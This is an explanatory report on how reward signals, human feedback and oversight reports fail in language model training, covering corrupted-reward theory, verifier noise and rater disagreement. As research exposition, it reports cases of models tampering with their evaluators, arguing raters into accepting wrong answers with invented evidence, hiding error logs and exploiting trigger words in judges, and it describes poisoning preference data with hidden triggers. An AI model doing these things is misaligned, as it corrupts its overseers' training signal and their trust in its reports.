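# Corrupted and degraded training signals: how reward, human feedback and oversight reports fail

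## The training signal and the points at which it can fail

A training signal is any information about a model's behaviour that a training process uses to update the model, such as a numerical reward, a human judgement or a program's grade. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first train them to continue text from the web. They then use training signals to make the models answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. Developers can convey their intentions to the model only through the signal, so a fault in the signal can become a trait of the model.

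A person or a model can make a training signal false, as when a chatbot learns to sound right to its raters. A signal can also lose information when no one is steering it toward a false conclusion, as when tired raters click carelessly or a batch of ratings goes missing.

### Where rewards come from

Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, illustrates it with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat's policy, the rule that determines its actions, at first switches the heater on and off regardless of the temperature. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Over many episodes, training makes rewarded actions more likely, until the policy heats the room when it is cold. In a language model, the policy is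 the model itself, and an action is usually a whole response to a prompt.

A thermometer can supply the thermostat's reward, but no instrument measures whether advice is helpful, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on human judgments. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices and supply rewards in the annotators' place. The reward model usually gives each response a score *r* and estimates the probability that an annotator prefers response 1 to response 2 as σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where the logistic function σ converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Finally, the policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

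*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards in this procedure. The first is the correctness of the response, which experts could establish if they had no time limit. The second is the judgment of an ordinary rater in a hurry. The third is an automatic imitation of that judgment, and it is the only one that training uses.

When answers can be checked, developers can replace the raters with a verifier, a program or model that marks an output right or wrong. It might compare a final answer with an answer key or run code against tests. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in it. In a common version, the policy writes several responses to one problem and the verifier scores each 1 or 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's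 average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Only responses that score above the group's average are reinforced, so an error that adds the same amount to every score in the group doesn't affect training.

### Working definitions

The literature has no settled terms for distinguishing signals that someone or something falsified from signals that lost information. The definitions below are working definitions for this report, and other authors distinguish the two differently.

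The *evaluator* is the person, reward model or program that judges the behaviour. The *true reward* is the behaviour's value according to what the designers intended, and the *observed reward* is the value the training process received. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) builds a formal model on that distinction. *Corruption* means any mismatch between true and observed reward, whatever its cause. One of the paper's examples is a boat-racing program that circled in a lagoon, hit the same targets repeatedly for points, and lost every race.

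A *systematic error* has a consistent direction, whether or not anyone intended it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives an unusually clear example. A code change introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty that keeps the text natural. Training therefore produced readable text that was as bad as possible. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish.

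A *deceptive failure* is a false signal that occurs because its source, or the model being judged, chose to mislead or learned to do so in training. This definition leaves open whether a model can intend anything. *Degradation* means that noise, dilution or loss has left the signal with less information than it should carry, without any aim to mislead. A loss is *flagged* when the receiver knows that a reading is missing, and *silent* when the receiver mistakes the gap for a normal reading. The flipped sign is neither deception nor degradation, because nobody meant to mislead and the signal lost no information, since flipping it back would have restored it.

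An evaluator's *false-positive rate* is the share of bad outputs it marks good, and its *false-negative rate* is the share of good outputs it marks bad.

### From behaviour to update

A signal in RLHF passes through six stages: what the model did, what the evaluator could see, what the evaluator concluded, what was recorded, what a reward model learned from the record, and how the policy changed. Training with a verifier usually doesn't use a reward model.

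At the start of the chain, the model may do something other than the task. A coding model with write access to its own tests can rewrite them, which is a form of *reward tampering*, where a model changes the process that produces the reward instead of doing the work. Gupta and Joshi tabulate one experiment in which a small model that could overwrite its evaluator did so in 99.9% of cases and solved 1.2% of the problems. A length limit can also degrade the signal. A response that hits the limit stops before its answer, and penalizing it for stopping early adds noise because the penalty applies whether or not the reasoning was sound.

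The evaluator sees only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can send its error messages where the user will never read them. If the log shows no errors, the assistant could have left the system untouched or hidden a failure. A user who reads such logs optimistically prefers the runs with hidden errors, and training reinforces the hiding. The log is an *oversight report*, an account of what a model did or why for the people who supervise it. The model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, can be another. Evaluators also miss information that no one has hidden. Lang and colleagues point out that users who give ChatGPT a thumbs-up have often not seen the web pages the answer is based on.

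Evaluators can also misjudge the part they do see. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for the answer. After RLHF against a reward model built for this task, human approval rose by 6.0 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and the share of wrong answers that people judged correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model had learned to argue better for wrong answers, partly by selecting or inventing evidence. Carelessness also makes evaluators' judgments less reliable. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists boredom, fading attention and time pressure among its causes, and notes that annotators paid per example have a reason to cut corners.

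Verifiers also make errors, which are seldom random. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of 226,000 responses rejected by a rule-based checker found 38.5% of them correct, and that most of these had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

The signal can also fail when the annotator's judgment is recorded. The data often show only which response was chosen and which was rejected, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes, so "slightly better" and "far better" become the same entry. The record can also be corrupted on purpose through *data poisoning*, the deliberate insertion of false or specially chosen examples into training data. Casper and colleagues imagine an annotator who plants a hidden trigger in the model by preferring the harmful response whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, but they add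 that nobody yet knew how feasible such an attack on RLHF would be. When a verifier provides the signal, the record is its answer key. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats wrong answer keys as harder to fix than faulty checkers, which engineers can often repair.

A small amount of false data can distort a reward model's preferences well beyond the domain of that data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that training a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain inverted its preferences across seven other domains, so an attacker would not need to insert many such pairs. Random noise has a milder effect. Under the logistic formula, if 75% of annotators prefer one response to another, the reward model learns a score difference of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. If a fifth of the recorded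 choices flip at random, the 75% becomes 65% and the difference shrinks to about 0.62, but it keeps its sign. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes the whole procedure as inferring a hidden reward from noisy preferences that may differ from person to person.

Reward models also pick up biases that nobody planted. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that surface features of a response, such as verbosity, had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with people's choices.

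The last point at which the training signal can fail is the update itself. If every response in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the verifier makes no mistakes. The update can also magnify a deceptive failure. In another of Gupta and Joshi's cases, a language model judge tended to approve responses that merely opened like reasoning. The update made exploiting this existing weakness the policy's main behaviour, and by the end of training 94.26% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

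### Two policies, one winner

The kind of fault matters, as a small calculation shows. In this example, policy A succeeds 60% of the time and policy B 50%, and a developer scores 1,000 attempts by each.

| What happens to the marks | A's score | B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 50% | A |
| A fault flips 20% of them at random | 56% | 50% | A |
| 20% go missing at random, and the developer leaves them out | 60% | 50% | A |
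| 20% go missing at random and count as failures | 48% | 40% | A |
| 20% of A's marks alone go missing and count as failures | 48% | 50% | B |
| B makes 40% of its failures look like successes | 60% | 70% | B |

With random flips, A keeps four fifths of its 60 points, which is 48, and gains a fifth of its 40 points of failure, which is 8. B gains exactly as much as it loses. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the general rule:

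expected observed reward = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) × true reward

Here ρ₀ is the false-positive rate and ρ₁ the false-negative rate. With both at 0.2, the multiplier is 0.6, so a ten-point gap shrinks to six. The better policy still scores higher as long as the two rates add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the marks carry no information, and if they add up to more than 1, the worse policy scores higher.

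More data can make up for this kind of damage. With 1,000 attempts per policy, the clean gap is about 4.5 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Random loss that the developer knows about lowers this ratio to about 4.0, and random flipping lowers it to about 2.7. With flipped marks, about 2,800 attempts per policy would restore the ratio to 4.5.

More data does not correct for B's disguise, and every further attempt makes the wrong verdict look more certain. Half of B's attempts fail, and 40% of those failures pass as successes, which adds 20 points to B's score. B would overtake A by disguising just over a fifth of its failures. The false marks in this case are 10% of the total, half as many as with random flips, but they change the winner because only B's failures are disguised. If A also passed off 40% of its failures as successes, A would score 76% and B 70%,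 and A would win again.

The fifth row shows silent loss, a kind of degradation that involves no deception. For example, A may write longer answers, 20% of which exceed a time limit, and the software records a zero for each. These zeros cause the wrong policy to be selected, just as the disguise does.

During training A and B are usually two tendencies of one model, and the update strengthens whichever scores higher.

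### A provisional test

The example suggests a test for any faulty signal, which is whether its errors are independent of the behaviour being judged or depend on it in a way that changes which behaviour scores highest. The test is provisional, and its result does not depend on whether anyone meant to mislead.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest published distinction to this one, between random and systematic verifier errors. Errors are random if, once the true reward is fixed, they do not depend on the question or the answer, and systematic if they do. Random errors keep the same false-positive and false-negative rates throughout training, but systematic errors can become more or less frequent because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them.

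To see what each kind of fault does, they trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted faults in an otherwise perfect verifier. Randomly flipping a moderate share of the verifier's judgements slowed learning but hardly changed the models' final performance. One systematic fault, rejecting correct answers in a certain mathematical format, had the same effect, because the models stopped using that format and kept learning. A fault that depends on the model's behaviour therefore doesn't always do lasting harm, which is why the test has a second half.

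False positives did much more damage. Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the models began to write code they could not run, followed by an arbitrary number. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. The models never learned to use a trigger that worked only half the time.

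Real verifiers rarely meet the test's independence condition. Cai and colleagues' formula assumes that error rates do not vary with the question or the answer. They acknowledge that deployed verifiers break this assumption, citing model-based judges that accept 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that begin with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Measuring error rates before training is not enough to rule out failure either. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier could have a very low false-positive rate at the outset, because the policy had not yet found the trigger, and still lead to complete collapse.

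## Formal models of wrong and missing rewards

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each state. The learning program, or agent, chooses the actions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the standard version, the agent receives the true reward at every step. In one extension, the reward it receives can be false, and in another, the reward can be missing.

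### False rewards

Everitt and colleagues add a single component to the standard model and call the result a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. Each state *s* has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. A corruption function C takes the state and its true reward and returns the number that reaches the agent, so the observed reward is

R̂(s) = C(s, R(s))

Where the reward is not corrupted, C returns the true reward unchanged. The agent doesn't know R or C, only the class of environments it might be in. Its *regret* is the true reward that the best policy for the actual environment would have earned over *t* steps, minus the true reward that the agent earned. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all environments in the class.

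The paper's model has no term for what an agent was trying to do, so it gives a short-circuited sensor and a hijacked reward channel the same form. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The corruption function for that state is C(shower, r) = 1, whatever the true reward r. In another example, an intelligent agent hijacks its own reward channel and gives itself the maximum. This is also modelled as a state, "channel hijacked", with C(hijacked, r) = 1. Everitt and colleagues note that one could even drop C and list two reward functions, the true one and the observed one. The two cases may differ in their transition probabilities, since a hijack probably takes a longer and more deliberate series of actions than a walk to the shower. But an agent that reached the hijacked state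 by accident would receive the same signal there.

The corruption function is fixed, so every visit to the shower returns the same false reward of 1. Averaging many readings doesn't remove this error as it would random noise. The function also depends on the state, and the agent chooses which states to visit, so training can lead it to states where the reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues simulated this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, a goal tile gave a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. They ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from observed rewards, for a million steps. Its observed reward averaged 0.923 and its true reward 0.009. Adding three more goal tiles left both figures almost unchanged.

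### The no-free-lunch theorem

Q-learning treats every observed reward as the true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that distrusting rewards is not enough, in general, for an agent to do better. Suppose rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the class of environments contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy.

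The proof builds a twin for each environment that looks the same to the agent but reverses what is good and bad.

1. Take any environment, with true reward R and corruption function C. Mirror the true reward by setting R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s). The best states become the worst.
2. Adjust the corruption to compensate by setting C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). Both new functions belong to the class, because the class contains all of them.
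3. Compare the observed rewards. In the twin, the agent receives C⁻(s, R⁻(s)) = C(s, 1 − (1 − R(s))) = C(s, R(s)), the same number as in the original. With identical observations, the agent behaves identically in both.
4. If the policy earns a true total of G over *t* steps in the original, it earns *t* − G in the twin.
5. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the original. The highest possible total in the twin is then *t* − m. The policy's regret is M − G in the original and (*t* − m) − (*t* − G) = G − m in the twin. These add up to M − m whatever the policy does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.
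6. Choose as the original the environment with the largest gap between M and m. That gap is the greatest regret any policy can suffer in the class, and no policy can guarantee less than half of it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 for baking cakes. In one environment, the shower is truly worth 0 and the cakes 0.8. In a second, the shower is truly worth 1 and the cakes 0.2, because the kitchen sensor inverts the reward. Over 100 steps, a robot that always bakes has no regret in the first environment and a regret of 80 in the second. A robot that always showers has a regret of 80 in the first and none in the second. A robot that divides its time equally has a regret of 40 in each, which is the lowest possible worst-case regret.

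The theorem concerns the worst case when every corruption function is allowed. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since allowing them all removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. A particular faulty sensor may still be repairable. The proof pairs an environment where the sensors are accurate with one where every sensor reports exactly the opposite of the truth, so it no longer applies if a designer can rule out the second environment. But it does show that the knowledge needed to rule it out must come from somewhere other than the rewards.

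The paper's conclusion also slightly overstates the result by presenting it as proof that no agent can outperform a random one without some assumption about the corruption. For example, suppose an environment has two states and ten actions, nine of which lead to the first state and one to the second. An agent that picks actions at random spends 90% of its time in the first state, so its regret is 0.9 per step if only the second state has any true reward. An agent that alternates between the states has a regret of at most about 0.5 per step, whatever the true rewards are.

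In all of Everitt and colleagues' examples, corrupt states have a high observed reward but a true reward at or near zero, so they cannot assume that the observed reward is always close to the true one. They instead limit how many states can be corrupt. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) assumes that corruption is "spiky" relative to some measure of distance between states, meaning that false rewards stand out from the rewards of nearby states.

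### Agents that allow for corruption

Everitt and colleagues' second negative result shows that limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough by itself, even for an agent that knows rewards may be false. The agent starts with beliefs about which environments are likely, treats each observed reward as evidence about the true reward, and acts to maximise expected true reward.

The assumptions are generous to this agent. The designers may have made some states safe, meaning that their rewards are never corrupt, and at most *q* of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay wherever it likes. Good states are also plentiful: for any threshold δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states are truly worth less than δ, so at least half of them are worth 0.5 or more. Even so, for any number of risky states *n* and any *q* from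 2 up to *n*, there are classes of environments in which the agent's worst-case regret per step approaches

1 − 1/*n*

as time goes on. An ordinary agent that simply maximises observed reward does equally badly.

An example with six risky states, of which at most two are corrupt, illustrates the argument. The agent can move to any state in one step, and the observed rewards in states 1 to 6 are 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. After visiting all six, the agent settles on the state that looks best given its beliefs. If it chooses state 6, it observes a reward of 1, but it would have made the same observations if states 1 and 6 were both corrupt, with true rewards of 1 and 1/6. In that case it gets 1/6 per step forever while an informed agent gets 1, so its regret is 5/6 per step. A more cynical agent could distrust high readings and settle on state 1, but if no state is corrupt, the true reward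 there is 1/6 and the regret is again 5/6. With 100 risky states, the same construction gives a regret of 0.99.

This too is a worst-case result, and an agent whose initial beliefs happen to match its environment may do very well. The proof also requires those beliefs to single out one favourite state, which fails only for a negligible set of beliefs, such as some very uniform ones. The agent fails because no data it can observe distinguishes the environment where its favourite state is good from the one where that state is nearly worthless, so I don't think the result shows that modelling corruption is pointless. Everitt and colleagues propose two remedies. One is quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among the options with high observed reward. The other is to give the agent better data.

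### Cross-checking one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while in that state, so any fault there affects what it learns. The robot, for example, learns what showering is worth while its sensor is short-circuited. With *decoupled feedback*, an agent in state *s* receives a report, possibly blank, about a randomly drawn state *s′*. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen what showering is worth. Everitt and colleagues assume that a fault depends on where the agent is when it receives the report, not on which state the report describes. They also assume that the agent receives false reports in at most *q* states, and true or blank reports in all the others.

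Under that assumption, the agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* states whose reports are not blank. In the second case, the agent can find the true reward by majority vote. With 2*q* + 1 reports, at most *q* are false, so at least *q* + 1 are true and agree with one another. Once the agent knows the true rewards, its average regret falls toward zero.

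The paper works through an example with two states. Each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states is corrupt. In the table, (0, 1) means a reward of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, and # marks a blank.

| Kind of feedback | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
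| Ordinary | (0, #) | (#, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would require both states to be corrupt, which is ruled out by assumption. With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would also require both states to be corrupt. The answer could still be (0, 0), if state 2 is corrupt, or (1, 1), if state 1 is corrupt.

The agent with decoupled feedback was also somewhat lucky. The theorem guarantees success when there are more than 2*q* observers, which means at least three when *q* is 1, and this agent had two. Had the reports in state 2 been (1, 1), the agent would have known that one of the two states was corrupt but not which one, and a third observer would have let it tell.

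Everitt and colleagues use the theorem to compare ways of teaching an agent what people value. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes each state's reward only from that state, so the theorem's conditions are met only if there is no corruption. An agent that infers rewards by watching a person act learns mainly about states that are easy to reach, which may not be enough. Learning from stories does better, since a story heard almost anywhere can describe almost any state. Occasional careful evaluations by a supervisor also do better, if the agent can receive them somewhere safe, such as the laboratory.

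The theorem guarantees success in a finite expected time, but the proof relies on a random walk, and its bound grows very quickly, reaching roughly 8 × 10¹⁶ steps for a five-by-five grid with five actions. A more serious limit is that a vote helps only if most observers are free of the fault. If a supervisor has the same misconception wherever the agent asks, every report is wrong in the same way, and Everitt and colleagues accept that misjudgements of this kind probably need different assumptions. The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to decoupled feedback, because without a limit on *q* the agent cannot distinguish no corruption from consistent corruption everywhere.

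### Rewards marked as unobserved

Blank reports play a small part in Everitt and colleagues' model but are the main subject of Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024). *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* introduces a model of the same name for tasks where a supervisor may be absent or a sensor may break. The model adds a second process, the monitor, which has its own states, actions and rewards. The environment generates a reward at every step, but the agent sees only what the monitor passes on, which is either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobserved". The agent's goal is still to maximise the sum of all environment and monitor rewards, including those it never sees.

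In their example, another household robot spills water while the owner is out. It receives no penalty, but the spill is as undesirable as it would have been with the owner watching. The robot should not treat the missing penalty as a sign that the owner doesn't mind, and it gains nothing by damaging the sensors or spilling water where nobody will look. This is because the monitor affects only the rewards the robot sees, not the actual value of its behaviour. By contrast, the software assistant described earlier gained from hiding its error messages because its training counted only what the user saw.

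Missing rewards also differ from the sparse rewards in games, where most moves earn zero and only a win earns something. An agent can learn from a zero because it is an observed reward, but the symbol ⊥ gives no information about the reward. Parisi and colleagues warn that ignoring ⊥ or replacing it with an arbitrary number can lead to poor or even dangerous behaviour.

How much the agent can learn depends on which rewards it can observe. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) distinguishes three cases. A problem is *solvable* if some policy is optimal under every reward function that fits what the agent can observe. It is *unsolvable* if no policy is optimal under all of them, so the agent can never know whether it has found the best one. It is *hopeless* if every policy is optimal under some such reward function, as when the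 agent never sees any reward. As in the no-free-lunch theorem, the difficulty is that different environments can produce identical observations. Here, though, the environments can differ only in the rewards the agent can never observe, and the agent can find out which those are.

That knowledge lets the agent limit its caution to rewards it can never observe. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* with a choice of three directions. Right leads to a snake and up leads to gold bars. Left leads either to another snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. An agent following a *minimax-optimal* policy assumes that every reward it can never observe has its lowest possible value, and does the best it can under that assumption. It therefore takes the gold, even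 if left actually leads to the treasure.

Kazemipour and colleagues give an algorithm that learns such policies and prove a limit on how many steps it does noticeably worse than the minimax-optimal policy. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If a monitor reveals a reward one time in twenty, the limit is twenty times higher than if it always reveals it, and they show that this dependence is essentially unavoidable. In one of their grid tests, some states were truly worth −10 but never showed their reward. The new algorithm learned to avoid these states, even when the monitor revealed other rewards only 5% of the time. An earlier algorithm kept returning to them because it never received evidence to correct its random initial guesses about them.

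An agent that explores in the usual way may never see some rewards that it could have observed. Many algorithms are optimistic, meaning that they assume an untested option is good, try it, and lower their estimate if the result is worse than expected. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe a corridor with a small coin nearby, a large coin at the far end, and a button that reveals what coins are worth but carries a penalty. An optimistic agent never presses the button, because doing so appears only to reduce its reward. It collects the small coin but sees no reward, so it goes on assuming that both coins are equally valuable. To find the best policy, it must first press the button, even though it knows that doing so is suboptimal.

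Neural networks can sometimes generalise to situations where rewards are unobserved. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained a robot to water plants in a room where it saw rewards only in the left half. Formally the problem is unsolvable, since no observation on the left can prove what watering is worth on the right. The robot nevertheless watered plants properly on both sides, because its reward model generalised to the right half. The researchers then added cacti to the right half, with a penalty for watering them that the robot never saw. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although they looked different. The robot had thus succeeded in the first experiment because both halves of the room happened to follow the same rules. The researchers also trained 500 reward models and optimised the policy against pessimistic samples from them. This cut the watering of one unfamiliar type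 of plant to about a fifth, while familiar plants got slightly more water than before.

All these guarantees assume that any number the agent sees is true, so they cover rewards that are flagged as missing but offer no protection against false ones. The original definition of a monitor is broader, and Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues say that a monitor may alter rewards. The convergence results, however, require a *truthful* monitor, which either reveals the true reward or returns ⊥. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor could in principle return any number, and adopt the requirement to exclude pathological cases such as a monitor that always returns 0. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave noisy and adversarial rewards to future work.

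### Errors and erasures

With Everitt and colleagues' majority vote, an agent needs two extra observers of a state for each possible false report, but only one for each possible missing report. If up to *q* observers may report falsely, the agent needs 2*q* + 1 of them. If up to *q* may return a blank but none ever reports falsely, *q* + 1 are enough, because at least one will answer and its answer will be true. This second count is derived from their setup and is not a theorem in the paper. By the same reasoning, an agent facing up to *e* false reports and *b* blanks needs 2*e* + *b* + 1 observers, so that a majority of those who answer are right.

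Coding theory, the study of how to send messages over unreliable channels, draws the same distinction between *errors*, which change a symbol, and *erasures*, which remove it and leave a visible gap. The simplest protection is repetition. For example, a sender transmits the bit 1 as five copies, and the receiver accepts the majority value among the copies that arrive.

| What happens to 11111 | What the receiver has | Result |
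|---|---|---|
| Two copies flip | 1 0 1 1 0 | Reads 1, correct |
| Three copies flip | 0 0 1 1 0 | Reads 0, wrong |
| Four copies disappear and leave gaps | ? ? 1 ? ? | Reads 1, correct |
| All five disappear and leave gaps | ? ? ? ? ? | No reading, and the receiver knows it |
| Three copies disappear and the receiver records 0 for each | 0 0 1 1 0 | Reads 0, wrong |

A bit sent as five copies can be recovered after any two errors or any four known erasures. Claude Shannon's formulas for channel capacity, the most information a channel can reliably carry, show that random errors are also more damaging than marked erasures at the same rate. A channel that flips a fifth of its bits at random can carry at most about 0.28 bits of information per transmitted bit, compared with 0.8 for one that erases a fifth and marks the gaps.

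The last row of the table shows silent loss. The three bits were lost rather than flipped, but the receiver ends up with the same string as in the second row and makes the same mistake. In Everitt and colleagues' notation, a state where rewards vanish and the software records a zero has the corruption function C(s, r) = 0. The short-circuited shower has the same kind of function with a different constant. Silent loss therefore falls under their model of false rewards, so both negative results apply to it and the guarantees for truthful monitors do not.

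Silent loss is also one-sided, whereas random flipping is not. If the sender had transmitted 0, recording a zero for each lost copy would have done no harm. Loss distorts only readings that differ from the default value, so missing rewards make good behaviour look worse and missing penalties make bad behaviour look better.

An experiment by Mohammedalamen and Bowling shows how this affects a learned policy. In this version of the watering task, the robot could ask for monitoring at each step, which reduced its reward by 0.2. Watering a dry plant earned 1 and overwatering earned −1, whether or not the robot saw the reward. The best policy is to ask for monitoring early on, learn what watering is worth, and then stop asking. A robot that estimated the unseen rewards with a learned model followed this policy. Another robot treated every unobserved reward as 0 and kept asking for monitoring throughout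 training, because watering a dry plant appeared to be worth 0.8 with monitoring (1 minus the 0.2 penalty) and 0 without it. The true values were 0.8 and 1.

A third robot discarded every step with an unobserved reward. This avoided recording false zeros, but the robot still learned to pay for monitoring whenever it watered a plant. In the earlier comparison of two policies, leaving out missing marks did no harm because the marks went missing at random. Here the robot's own choices determined which rewards it saw, so it discarded every example of the behaviour it needed to learn, watering without monitoring.

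## Degradation: noisy, weak and missing feedback

A robot that never sees some of its rewards is an extreme case of degraded feedback. In language model training, the problems are mostly milder. A rater may click the wrong response by accident, or two careful raters may disagree because they want different things. A form may have no room for what a rater noticed, and some labels never arrive. Adding raters averages out accidental clicks, but it can't resolve a difference in values or recover what the form never recorded.

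### How often raters agree

To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to compare responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. Random choices between two responses would agree half the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, about as well as one contractor predicts another. For other contractors, their accuracy was 69.6%.

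In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another 73% of the time, slightly less often than they agreed with hired raters (77%). Agreement among the researchers was about 65% on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. It reached about 95% on pairs they had discussed, so many of the disagreements were probably oversights, though people also tend to give way in discussion. Agreement is lower when there are more options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, researchers choosing among four texts agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with hired raters on only 38% of sentiment comparisons and 46% of summary comparisons.

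An agreement rate doesn't reveal why people disagree. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each rater independently picks it with probability *q*. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

A rate of 72.6% then implies that *q* is about 0.84, or 16 mistakes in every 100 labels. But the rate would be the same if nobody made mistakes and 84% of people truly preferred one response in each pair. Comparing raters with experts doesn't distinguish these explanations either. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), annotators agreed with the researchers on 81.0% of pairs and with one another on 70%. Given the 81.0%, the formula predicts that annotators would agree with one another on 69% of pairs, whether the researchers were always right or merely shared the majority's taste.

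Asking the same person twice is more informative, because someone with a settled preference should give the same answer both times. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, use such checks to distinguish genuine preferences from those people construct on the spot and from "non-attitudes", answers given by people who have no opinion. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They report that the inconsistency skews in a particular direction. If so, recruiting more annotators of the same kind would not remove it.

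However, consistency checks can miss differences in how annotators interpret a criterion. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both can answer with perfect consistency. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that where annotators' values really differ, the way developers combine the judgements determines which interpretations the model can still learn from. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that a rater's own state may also shift between labels. This remains a hypothesis, and it is hard to test because the available data typically contain only the prompt, the responses and the choice.

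### Coarse signals and missing labels

Even an accurate choice between two responses leaves out most of what the rater noticed. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, annotators also wrote down what was wrong with each summary. Of their comments, 77% concerned coverage, 16% accuracy and 5% coherence. A choice alone records none of this, although annotators made choices much faster than they wrote comments.

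Counting labels can also overestimate the amount of information in the feedback. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the developers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

A verifier's mark is coarser still, because it covers a whole solution. Training applies that mark to every word, so if a mistake follows nine sound steps, all ten steps count as failures. The mark also becomes less informative as the model improves. An error-free mark carries an average of one bit of information if the model succeeds half the time, but only about 0.29 bits if it succeeds 95% of the time.

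Labels are rarely missing at random. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* excludes pairs on which anyone was indifferent from its measure of agreement. Both practices remove difficult cases, so the published agreement rates probably overstate how often raters agree.

How much losing labels hurts training depends on the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on as few as eight maths problems in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model with extra mathematical pretraining, gained 29.7 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard maths benchmark, before its training reward levelled off. A run with 2,048 problems was no better at that stage. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which lacks that pretraining, gained 10.8 points, and its reward levelled off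 after 55 steps, compared with 302 for the Qwen model.

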